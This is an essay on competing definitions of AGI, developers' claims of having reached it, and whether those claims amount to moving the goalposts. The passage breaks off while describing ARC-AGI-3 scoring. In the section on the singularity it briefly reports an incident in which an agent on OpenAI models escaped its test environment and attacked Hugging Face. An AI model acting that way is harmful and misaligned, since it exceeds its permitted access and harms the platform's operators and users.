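# Claims of AGI by AI Developers: Marketing, Substance and Moving Goalposts

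## What counts as AGI, and what does it mean to move the goalposts?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, though people disagree about where the threshold lies. In September 2026, OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The following week, the AI researcher Toby Walsh said he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*).

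The dispute over AGI claims predates Astra. Several developers, the companies that build leading AI models, have for years said that AGI is their goal, and critics have long called their talk of it marketing. Enthusiasts, who hold that AGI is here or close, complain that sceptics invent a harder test whenever a machine passes the old one. Sceptics reply that developers lower the standard until they have something to announce.

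Both complaints assume there was a standard for AGI, but the term has been defined loosely over its history. Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 article on military technology, for systems that rival the human brain and can replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that the term caught on among researchers who felt their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everybody else's research.

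Early descriptions of generally intelligent machines included physical tasks. Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon grease a car and play office politics, and the later "coffee test" required a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry. According to Mitchell, common definitions then dropped physical tasks, and AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a further narrowing, to most of the economically valuable tasks that a person can do at a computer.

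### The main kinds of definition

The best-known definition of AGI is economic. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not list the work, specify what share counts as "most", or identify which humans the system must outperform. It also does not mention physical labour. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) infer that OpenAI did not mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They like that the definition focuses on what a system can do rather than how it works internally, and they see economic value as a possible yardstick. But they worry that a system produces this value only once someone deploys it, which law or custom may prevent for reasons unrelated to its ability.

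A different tradition measures learning. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so a long list of skills it already has is little evidence of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests that grew out of Chollet's paper, accordingly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its current test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Performance is measured by the number of moves a player needs to solve a game on first contact. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a system beats the test when it needs no more moves than humans do, averaged over games that the foundation keeps private. The foundation tested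 roughly 500 members of the public, and the human figure for each level is the median number of moves among those who completed it.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale rather than a single threshold. They grade a system by how well it performs (depth) and over how many tasks (breadth). A general system at level 1, "Emerging", is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. Level 2, "Competent", requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Level 3 requires the 90th percentile and level 4 the 99th. A level 5 system outperforms every human, which the group calls artificial superintelligence. Above level 1, systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults fluent in English. In September 2023 the group put ChatGPT and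 its rivals at level 1.

Morris and colleagues also placed other people's definitions on the scale. Several older ones, including Legg's, fall at level 2, while the one in OpenAI's Charter falls at level 4. Two people can therefore both say "AGI" when one means a system that matches the median skilled adult and the other means one that matches the top one percent. The scale also has no test for deciding which level a system has reached. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks to include, and they said only that the share a system must pass would be very high and probably not 100%.

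DeepMind's later proposal for measuring AGI uses a different comparison group. Burnell and colleagues propose testing ten mental faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Outperforming half of this group is easier than outperforming half of skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues think even a score in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny before anyone drew a conclusion.

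*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a psychometric definition that requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI, using test batteries built on a standard theory of human abilities.

Some researchers reject the idea of AGI altogether. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan", told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence in machines or in people, because abilities trade off against each other. In her example, young children learn quickly and flexibly, and for the same reason they plan badly.

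### One imagined system

Suppose a developer builds an office assistant that does better on most computer tasks than 60% of the adults who are skilled at them. It can learn a new kind of task and become just as good at it, but needs twenty times as many attempts as a person. It forgets what it learned last week unless someone reminds it, and it stops for a human's approval before every major step.

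| Definition | Does the assistant count as AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 of Morris and colleagues | Yes | It is above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks and can learn new ones |
| OpenAI's Charter | No | It waits for approval, so it is not highly autonomous |
| ARC Prize | No | It learns far less efficiently than a human |
| *A Definition of AGI* | No | Its weak memory keeps it below 100% |

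If the developer then removes the approval step and changes nothing else, whether the assistant meets the Charter's definition depends on how one reads "outperform humans". Someone who takes this to mean outperforming the median worker can announce AGI, at least if physical work does not count, but not someone who follows Morris and colleagues and places the Charter's threshold at the 99th percentile.

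Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried something similar with a claim that people do make, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the skill-acquisition and psychometric definitions and under DeepMind's levels. The result under the economic definition was undetermined because data were lacking on whether AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so another scorer might score some of them differently. Some disagreement among the definitions would still be hard to avoid, since they measure different things.

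### What wording does to forecasts

The best evidence that wording matters comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results. One question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do any of them better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

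The combined forecast reached a 50% chance for all tasks in 2047. For all occupations it reached 50% in 2116.

The two answers were 69 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. Differences between the two groups of respondents probably don't explain it, because the survey assigned people to the questions at random, and the questions had 1,714 and 774 respondents. The researchers calculated each date by fitting a probability curve to each person's replies, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average crossed 50%, so neither date is a typical respondent's answer.

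Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. The occupation question came after a series of questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, and thinking through examples may have made people more cautious. Only the task question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some respondents may have taken "occupations" to include physical work, or may have pictured employers actually adopting the machines despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, lends some support to that last suspicion. It describes the occupation forecast as one that requires economic deployment, a reading the question ruled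 out.

A smaller change, to the format of the question, also moved the dates. Half the respondents gave the year in which the probability would reach a given level, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. For the task question, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

These opinions date from 2023, the year of GPT-4, and are not current forecasts. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the survey as the latest large one of its kind. Newer polls asked different people different questions. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most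 of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected it by 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Participants in an open forecasting exercise had a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The two polls don't show how much of that twenty-year difference comes from the wording and how much from who chose to take part.

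Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement about AGI. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

### Here, near, and known how to build

Even when people agree on a definition, headline writers tend to merge three claims. One of these, "AGI is here", is about an existing system and can be checked by testing that system against a stated definition. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip supplier Nvidia, made this claim when he wrote after Astra's release that "AGI has arrived".

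"AGI is near" is a forecast, so it needs a date as well as a definition, and no test of a present system can prove it right or wrong. Shortly before the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mixed a claim about the present with a forecast when he called AGI "sort of" here, or "close, at least", as Information Age reported.

"We know how to build AGI" is a claim that known techniques will be enough, given sufficient computing power and engineering. Altman wrote in his January 2025 blog post *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew how. The claim is separate from any prediction of when AGI will arrive. Known techniques could be enough even if the chips and power stations take fifteen years to build, and AGI could still be near if they aren't, because someone might find the missing idea next spring.

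Evidence about one claim is often of little use in judging the others. If a model cannot count the letters in a word, that is evidence against "AGI is here" on a strict definition, but it has little bearing on what next year's model will be able to do.

### Tests that prove and tests that rule out

Most arguments about whether AGI is here rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Examples include ARC-AGI-3 and, when a lab gives it to a model, a bar exam. Leading systems eventually score so high on most benchmarks that the scores no longer distinguish them. Researchers call such benchmarks saturated.

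A benchmark tests only a sample of the abilities it is meant to measure, so a high score may not show that a model has the rest. The model may have seen the questions in its training data. A test that is a good guide to ability in people may also be a poor one for machines. Mitchell points out that a person who passes the bar exam can usually do many other things the exam does not check, but a machine with the same score may not be able to. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Science News in 2025 that developers' benchmark results were reasonable for comparing models but revealed little about ability in the real world.

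What a pass on an AGI test shows depends on whether the test is meant as a necessary criterion, a sufficient criterion or a full definition. A system must meet a necessary criterion to count as AGI, but meeting it does not prove that the system is AGI. Meeting a sufficient criterion does prove it. A full definition is both necessary and sufficient. ARC Prize treats its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark as only a necessary criterion. It expects a future AGI to be able to solve the benchmark under its standard testing conditions, but says it made clear at launch that a saturated score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

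Necessary criteria for AGI are much easier to write than sufficient ones. Morris and colleagues note that you can show a system is not AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot, but showing that it is AGI would mean testing it on an endless list of tasks. As a practical rule, they accept that once a system has passed the great majority of a broad and growing set of tests, any failures nobody has found yet are probably too odd to matter.

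People who propose public tests for AGI often don't say whether failing would rule AGI out or passing would establish it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic, proposed five tasks for judging AGI, including following a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a bug-free 10,000-line program. Morris and colleagues think failing some of these may show that a system is not AGI, but they doubt that passing all of them would show that it is. Anyone who wants to hold Marcus to his list first has to find out whether he meant the tasks as minimum requirements or as proof of AGI.

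### What an accuser has to show

To move the goalposts is to replace a criterion after a system has met it, or when one is about to miss it, in order to avoid the conclusion that the criterion was meant to settle. That is an accusation of bad faith, or at least of special pleading, and it needs four things to stand up:

- The same person or organisation holds the earlier position and the later one.
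- The earlier criterion is on record, and it is specific enough for others to tell whether a system met it.
- The speaker offered it as sufficient, if the complaint is that they now deny AGI, or as necessary, if the complaint is that they now assert it.
- The result prompted the change.

People most often overlook whether a criterion was offered as necessary or sufficient for AGI, and the distinction matters differently for sceptics and developers. A sceptic who said that no machine without a certain skill could be AGI can consistently remain unconvinced when a machine acquires that skill, because they never promised that the skill would be enough. If they had said "show me that and I will call it AGI", refusing would mean going back on their word. A company that publishes a definition of AGI has stated what AGI must be able to do. If it then announces AGI without showing that its system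 can do it, it has dropped its own necessary criterion. Someone who promised AGI by a certain year can also meet the deadline by quietly choosing an easier definition as the year approaches.

Many popular examples of moving the goalposts do not qualify, because the same person must have held both the old standard and the new one. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that passing for human in a text conversation should be enough to show that a machine is intelligent. Morris and colleagues now dismiss the test as inadequate because language models pass some versions of it, but Turing himself did not change his mind. Common definitions of AGI have also dropped the requirement that a machine be able to make coffee, which makes AGI easier to reach. An enthusiast who insisted on that requirement and dropped it when robots failed would be moving the goalposts, but a change in usage across a whole field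 does not show that any one person did so.

It is hardest to establish whether the result prompted the change, because motives are private and accusers usually have only the timing as evidence. Rewriting a criterion the week after a model passes it looks suspicious, but a result can also reveal a real flaw in a test, and the timing would then be the same.

### The AI effect

People suspected critics of raising the bar for machine intelligence long before the term AGI existed. The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The idea is usually traced to a remark that the computer scientist Larry Tesler made around 1970. Douglas Hofstadter made the remark famous in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "Tesler's Theorem", which he worded as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later said that he had actually defined intelligence, not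 AI, as whatever machines haven't done yet. His version is a jibe at human vanity, while Hofstadter's is closer to a joke about a research field whose successes come to be seen as ordinary software. Pamela McCorduck described the same pattern in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, also first published in 1979. She wrote that each time someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said that this was not thinking.

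Hofstadter's explanation is that people redefine "real intelligence" so that only humans have it, and dismiss whatever a machine has learned as mere mechanism. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* applies this to chess, which mattered less in discussions of intelligence after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and to the Turing test, which GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 with hardly any press coverage.

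The change in how people saw chess also has a less psychological explanation. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that playing at that level required broad intelligence, because every human who did it had some. Deep Blue played at that level but could do nothing else, which showed that chess didn't require broad intelligence. The researchers who took up the term AGI in those years were partly reacting to that discovery.

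In the article, Deni Ellis Béchard quotes a friend who thinks that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike or better if they had seen them. The friend may well be right, but this doesn't show that any particular sceptic has moved the goalposts, because the friend names no one who put a criterion on record and presented it as sufficient for AGI.

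## What have developers and enthusiasts claimed, and have they moved their goalposts?

In March 2023, researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main financial backer, published a paper about GPT-4 called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete form of AGI. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that critics accused them of hyping a commercial product, and that Sam Altman himself called GPT-4 "still flawed, still limited". The paper's claims were more cautious than its title, and the researchers listed abilities that GPT-4 lacked, including long-term memory and continual learning.

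That November, Jensen Huang said at the New York Times's DealBook Summit that AGI would arrive within five years, if AGI meant software that could score about as well as a normal person on a wide range of tests of basic intelligence.

By the end of 2024, Altman expected less of AGI than he once had. He had earlier called it a "magic intelligence in the sky", a phrase Futurism later quoted, and in 2023 OpenAI wrote that AGI could "elevate humanity". At the 2024 DealBook Summit, he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and would "matter much less". He said the world would mostly go on as before and a long stretch of progress would separate AGI from superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field). He also said many of the dangers OpenAI had warned about would not come at the AGI stage. The Verge's Alex Heath reported the remarks under the headline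 "Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI".

In September of that year, Altman also wrote on his blog that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days", as the journalist Chris Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*. Three thousand days from then would be late 2032. A few months later, he told a Y Combinator video podcast that AGI might arrive in 2025, according to Goldman (2025) in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*.

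### Confidence and retreat in 2025

On 5 January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He did not say what the traditional understanding was. TIME explained the phrase with the Charter's definition, while VentureBeat (2025) used another of OpenAI's definitions, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Altman also predicted in the post that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produced, and he said OpenAI was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence.

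In a Bloomberg interview published around the same time, Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said he preferred OpenAI's five levels of progress, because each level would count as AGI to some people. As a rough test, he suggested that many people would consider a system more or less AGI if a company could hire it as a remote employee and it was a great software engineer. He also conceded that the goalposts would keep moving, which Marketing AI Institute's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is "Confident We Know How to Build AGI"* reported.

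Altman also said in that interview that OpenAI's newest system had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, an early version of the ARC Prize puzzles, where 85% counted as a pass. PYMNTS, a business news site, headlined its report "OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold". OpenAI employees posted teasers about new models, and some fans concluded that the company had built AGI in secret. On 20 January, Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold.

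In February 2025, Altman wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", a phrase quoted in the title of *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (Barfield, 2025). On 16 April, the day OpenAI released its o3 model, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog that he thought it was AGI, and asked readers how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. In June, Altman wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that ChatGPT was in some sense already more powerful than any human (The Washington Times, 2025).

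OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025. Many people had expected a breakthrough but saw modest improvements. Asked about the model on CNBC, Altman said AGI was "not a super useful term". *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance* (Sun, 2025) reports that he also acknowledged that GPT-5 could not yet learn continuously on its own.

Others also backed away from AGI claims. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in April that AGI was three to five years away, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Marc Benioff of Salesforce called AGI talk "hypnosis", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "benchmark hacking". Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* (2026) collected these remarks and offered the explanation that language models cannot reach AGI and the industry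 had noticed.

That explanation has become less convincing, because some of the same people were announcing AGI within the year. Goldman ties the retreat more loosely to GPT-5's disappointing launch, which fits the timing better but still doesn't explain Altman's complaints about the word. He made one in January 2025, when he was at his most confident, and another in August 2026, shortly before OpenAI released a model that the company's president linked to AGI.

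Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had avoided the term before the retreat began. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead described "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. He thought it could come as early as 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, kept the term AGI and defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. He too told reporters that the world was "on the cusp" of AGI, a bolder forecast under his demanding definition than under an easier one.

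### The word comes back

In September 2025 Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if models could not do things beyond human ability by 2030, according to Fortune (2025). That December, on the Big Technology podcast, he suggested everyone agree that "AGI kinda went whooshing by" and move on to defining superintelligence, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. "Okay, fine, we built AGIs," he said, though he also described a fuzzy period in which only some people think so. The same month, OpenAI's anniversary post *Ten years* (2025) still referred to "the path toward AGI".

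Altman's statements in 2026 followed a similar pattern. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but said a few days later that he had meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and that achieving AGI would take many medium-sized breakthroughs. Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes both statements. In July he said on one podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to Long Yue (龙玥) in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. He said on another podcast that month, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

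By August he was calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast and saying that declaring its arrival would have no significance. He nevertheless gave TIME a date for AGI, the end of 2026, in interviews for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026).

Greg Brockman had been more measured than Altman for most of the year. In trial testimony he put OpenAI at 80 percent of the way to AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he agreed that the definition of AGI was still unsettled. He admired Alan Turing for avoiding the same problem with "intelligence" by proposing a test.

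At the Astra briefing on 3 September, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", but he proposed no test for AGI. He guessed that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that no contract now depended on the term and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler objected in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman's hedging would make no difference, because every headline would be his closing line, "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried did use that line in her headline, but she also reported that Brockman left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

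Huang had made the claim first, in March 2026, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion within the next five to twenty years. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." He pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to keep its value. Later in the conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

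On an earnings call in August, Huang called AGI a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks. On 6 September he again announced that AGI had arrived, this time without limiting the claim to certain tasks, in a post that also noted how many Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train Astra. TechSpot (2026) compared the three statements and concluded that both times Huang declared AGI, he sounded as if he was trying to sell more chips.

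### Lowering the bar

These statements show four kinds of change, only some of which could count as moving the goalposts. The most serious accusation is that developers have loosened the definition of AGI so that they can announce they have achieved it.

OpenAI easily meets most of the conditions for that charge. It published the Charter's definition in 2018 and employs Brockman as its president. The definition is a necessary criterion, so by OpenAI's account a system that falls short of it is not AGI. Brockman spoke at the launch of a new model, which almost certainly prompted his remarks.

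OpenAI's criterion, "most economically valuable work", is vague enough to support almost any verdict. Its other definition, "generally smarter than humans", is no more precise. Speaking to Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans it meant, at what tasks, and with what tools. It is hard to show that a company has departed from criteria this loose. Brockman announced the result without applying either definition. Whether he dropped the Charter's requirement by doing so depends on whether Astra meets it.

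Altman's statements about GPT-5 come closer to lowering the bar for AGI. In August 2025 he conceded that the model could not learn continuously, and four months later he said "we built AGIs". The Microsoft team had also listed continual learning among the things GPT-4 lacked. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, includes memory and learning in its criteria and gives GPT-5 a score of only 57%. Altman's concession alone doesn't show whether he considered continuous learning a requirement for AGI or just a useful feature. If he considered it a requirement, he had to drop it or show that a newer model could do it before making the December claim. Otherwise, his two statements are consistent.

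His remark that AGI would "matter much less" is a weaker example of moving the goalposts, despite The Verge's headline. Altman lowered his forecast of AGI's effect on the world but said nothing about making the test for AGI easier. The two are connected, because a machine that outperformed people at most economically valuable work would almost certainly change the economy before long. But deployment can lag years behind ability, so AGI as the Charter defines it could still arrive with little immediate effect.

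Huang has used at least two definitions of AGI. In 2023 he described it as software that does about as well as a normal person on tests, and in March 2026 he accepted Fridman's test of whether AI could build a billion-dollar company. Kahn notes that this test is narrower than most definitions of AGI, because building a business does not require every human cognitive skill. Huang also offered little evidence that AI had passed it. TechSpot describes him as imagining agents that design influencers or run digital communities, which falls short of an example of such a company.

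It would still be hard to show that he switched definitions to avoid losing an argument. His five-year forecast from 2023 runs until late 2028, and language models were already doing well on many tests written for people, so he had no failed forecast to avoid admitting. He seems to have answered Fridman's question on Fridman's terms, which the resulting headlines left out.

Cowen's case is similar. A year before his verdict on o3, he wrote that AGI was not an especially well-defined concept and asked whether such a system could dribble a basketball "with smarts". In context, the question was a reason to stop using the term, not a test for AGI. He later changed his mind about using the term, though a hostile critic could say he dropped a necessary criterion for o3.

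### Postponing the date

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs its rival xAI, has moved his predicted dates more visibly than anyone. In 2020 he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he expected AI smarter than the smartest human in 2025, or within two years. At Davos in January 2026 he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. In July he wrote that "We are in the Singularity".

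| When Musk spoke | What he predicted | By when |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | Mid-2025 |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | 2025 or 2026 |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |

Musk has pushed back the year in his forecasts but kept roughly the same standard, a machine more intelligent than any person, though his wording has shifted a little. That is evidence that he is too optimistic about timing, but a late forecast alone is not a moved goalpost. His dates have slipped by less than two and a half years since 2020, so someone who added a few years to them would not necessarily have been far wrong.

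Altman said that AGI might arrive in 2025, then announced in December 2025 that it had already whooshed by, which invites the suspicion that he changed the definition to fit his forecast. But he did not invent the idea of a quiet arrival that December to rescue a failed forecast. According to Windows Central, he had predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive within five years and whoosh past with surprisingly little effect on society.

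Altman's prediction is very hard to prove wrong. If AGI can arrive without changing much, the absence of change does not count against a claim that it is here. To make the prediction testable, Altman would need to name an ability that the system has and its predecessors lacked, but on the podcast he offered a detailed standard only for superintelligence.

### Replacing AGI with superintelligence

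That standard is demanding. In Altman's words, a superintelligent system would do a better job as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory "than any person can even with the assistance of AI". Replacing AGI with superintelligence gives the developer a harder target, though critics sometimes call such a switch to a bigger word an evasion. Someone trying to claim an easy victory would choose a lower standard instead.

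Whether the switch to superintelligence is honest depends on what happened to the goal of AGI. *Reflections* described superintelligence as the next aim while OpenAI was, by its own account, still working towards AGI, and there is nothing suspicious about planning ahead. But by December Altman was proposing that everybody agree AGI had already been reached and passed, which would have settled the question without anyone checking whether it was true. He could have argued instead that GPT-5 or a successor met the definition still in OpenAI's Charter.

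His definition of superintelligence is also unusual in comparing the machine with a person who has AI to help. This is reasonable if the question is when people stop contributing anything. In chess, for some years a strong player with a computer could beat the computer alone, until the human had little left to add. But because better AI may also improve the human side, the standard may rise even if the definition stays the same.

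The meaning of "singularity" has moved in the opposite direction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the word in 2005 and predicted human-level AI around 2029, followed by accelerating progress until people and computers more or less merged around 2045. Altman's June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity* described a gradual change in which each new ability soon feels routine. When he said a year later that the singularity had arrived, he meant something much easier to reach than Kurzweil's version.

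But Altman had published his version thirteen months before he said it had come true, and he never endorsed Kurzweil's, so the charge fails. An incident in July 2026 prompted much of the talk of a singularity, when an agent running on OpenAI models escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group thought it was wrong to claim that the singularity had arrived. He argued that it would require AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself, whereas this agent was pursuing a task that people had given it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, adds that because Altman describes the singularity as gradual, people could treat each new capability as another sign that it has arrived.

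### Calling the term meaningless

Saying that AGI means nothing removes the criterion for judging claims about it. Some speakers lose nothing by this. Amodei defined "powerful AI" before the industry lost enthusiasm for the term AGI, and his definition is at least as specific as the ones it replaced. The record supports his statement that he has "always disliked" the older term. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, calls it "outdated", which is a judgement about vocabulary and does not change his forecast.

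OpenAI is in a more awkward position because it made AGI its purpose. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Goldman that Altman was trying to escape regulation. He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Tegmark may be right about the motive, but he offered no evidence for it, and researchers with nothing to sell have complained about the term's vagueness for years. Altman is right that the term is vague, even if he benefits from saying so.

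Yet he keeps using the term. In August 2026 he called AGI a poorly defined and irrelevant marketing term, but told the same podcast that it was at least close and forecast it for the end of the year. Huang called the milestone senseless and within weeks declared that it had been reached. If AGI has no settled meaning, neither does the claim that it has arrived. Either man can fairly say that the term is vague or that AGI is here, but anyone who says both should explain what they mean by AGI when they say it is here.

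Read charitably, Altman was describing how other people talk. He told the podcast that many people would look at current models and think AGI had arrived, which is true and commits him to very little. That reading does not cover his forecast to TIME, because a predicted date is useful only if someone can tell on that date whether AGI has arrived.

### The developers' reply

Altman answers that progress has no single threshold. On the Sources podcast, he said that people at OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI. The same idea appears in his earlier statements, including the "long continuation" he described in 2024 and the five levels. In October 2025, Stratechery asked him to sum up OpenAI's many deals in a sentence, and he began by listing "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence" together as the aim (*An Interview with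 OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*).

He is probably right about the ramp. Models have improved with each release, at different rates in different skills, and there may never be a day when AI goes from clearly not AGI to clearly AGI. This explains much of what looks like bad faith. An executive who sees progress as gradual may say "close", "sort of" and "basically there" within a few months without having changed his mind.

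Developers could still set a threshold for AGI even if progress is gradual. People age continuously, yet countries set a voting age that is somewhat arbitrary but known in advance. A developer could similarly name the tasks, the comparison group and the share that a system has to pass, as Google DeepMind's levels partly do. The reply also counts against OpenAI's own president, because gradual progress without a threshold gives no reason to welcome people to an era.

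Goldman cites a Wired report that people inside OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on how to measure AI progress might make it harder to declare AGI later. At the time, declaring AGI would have affected Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, so they may have been more worried about the contract than about publicity.

Altman has committed more readily to narrower goals. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* lists two: an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026, and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. These targets also need definitions, but people who have supervised interns have some idea of what the first should be able to do.

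## How much of OpenAI's "AGI era" claim did the evidence support?

In September 2026, Greg Brockman said it was reasonable to feel that the "AGI era" had begun, but he named no test for AGI. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he linked the idea to computer use, the ability to work a computer as a person would. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games without instructions, got more attention. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The best model had scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March.

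### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a player

The ARC Prize Foundation built 135 games for the benchmark. Each shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and offers at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players could not rely on outside knowledge. The first level of a game teaches its basic mechanic, and later levels combine it with others.

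To score a level, ARC Prize compares the player's moves with a human baseline:

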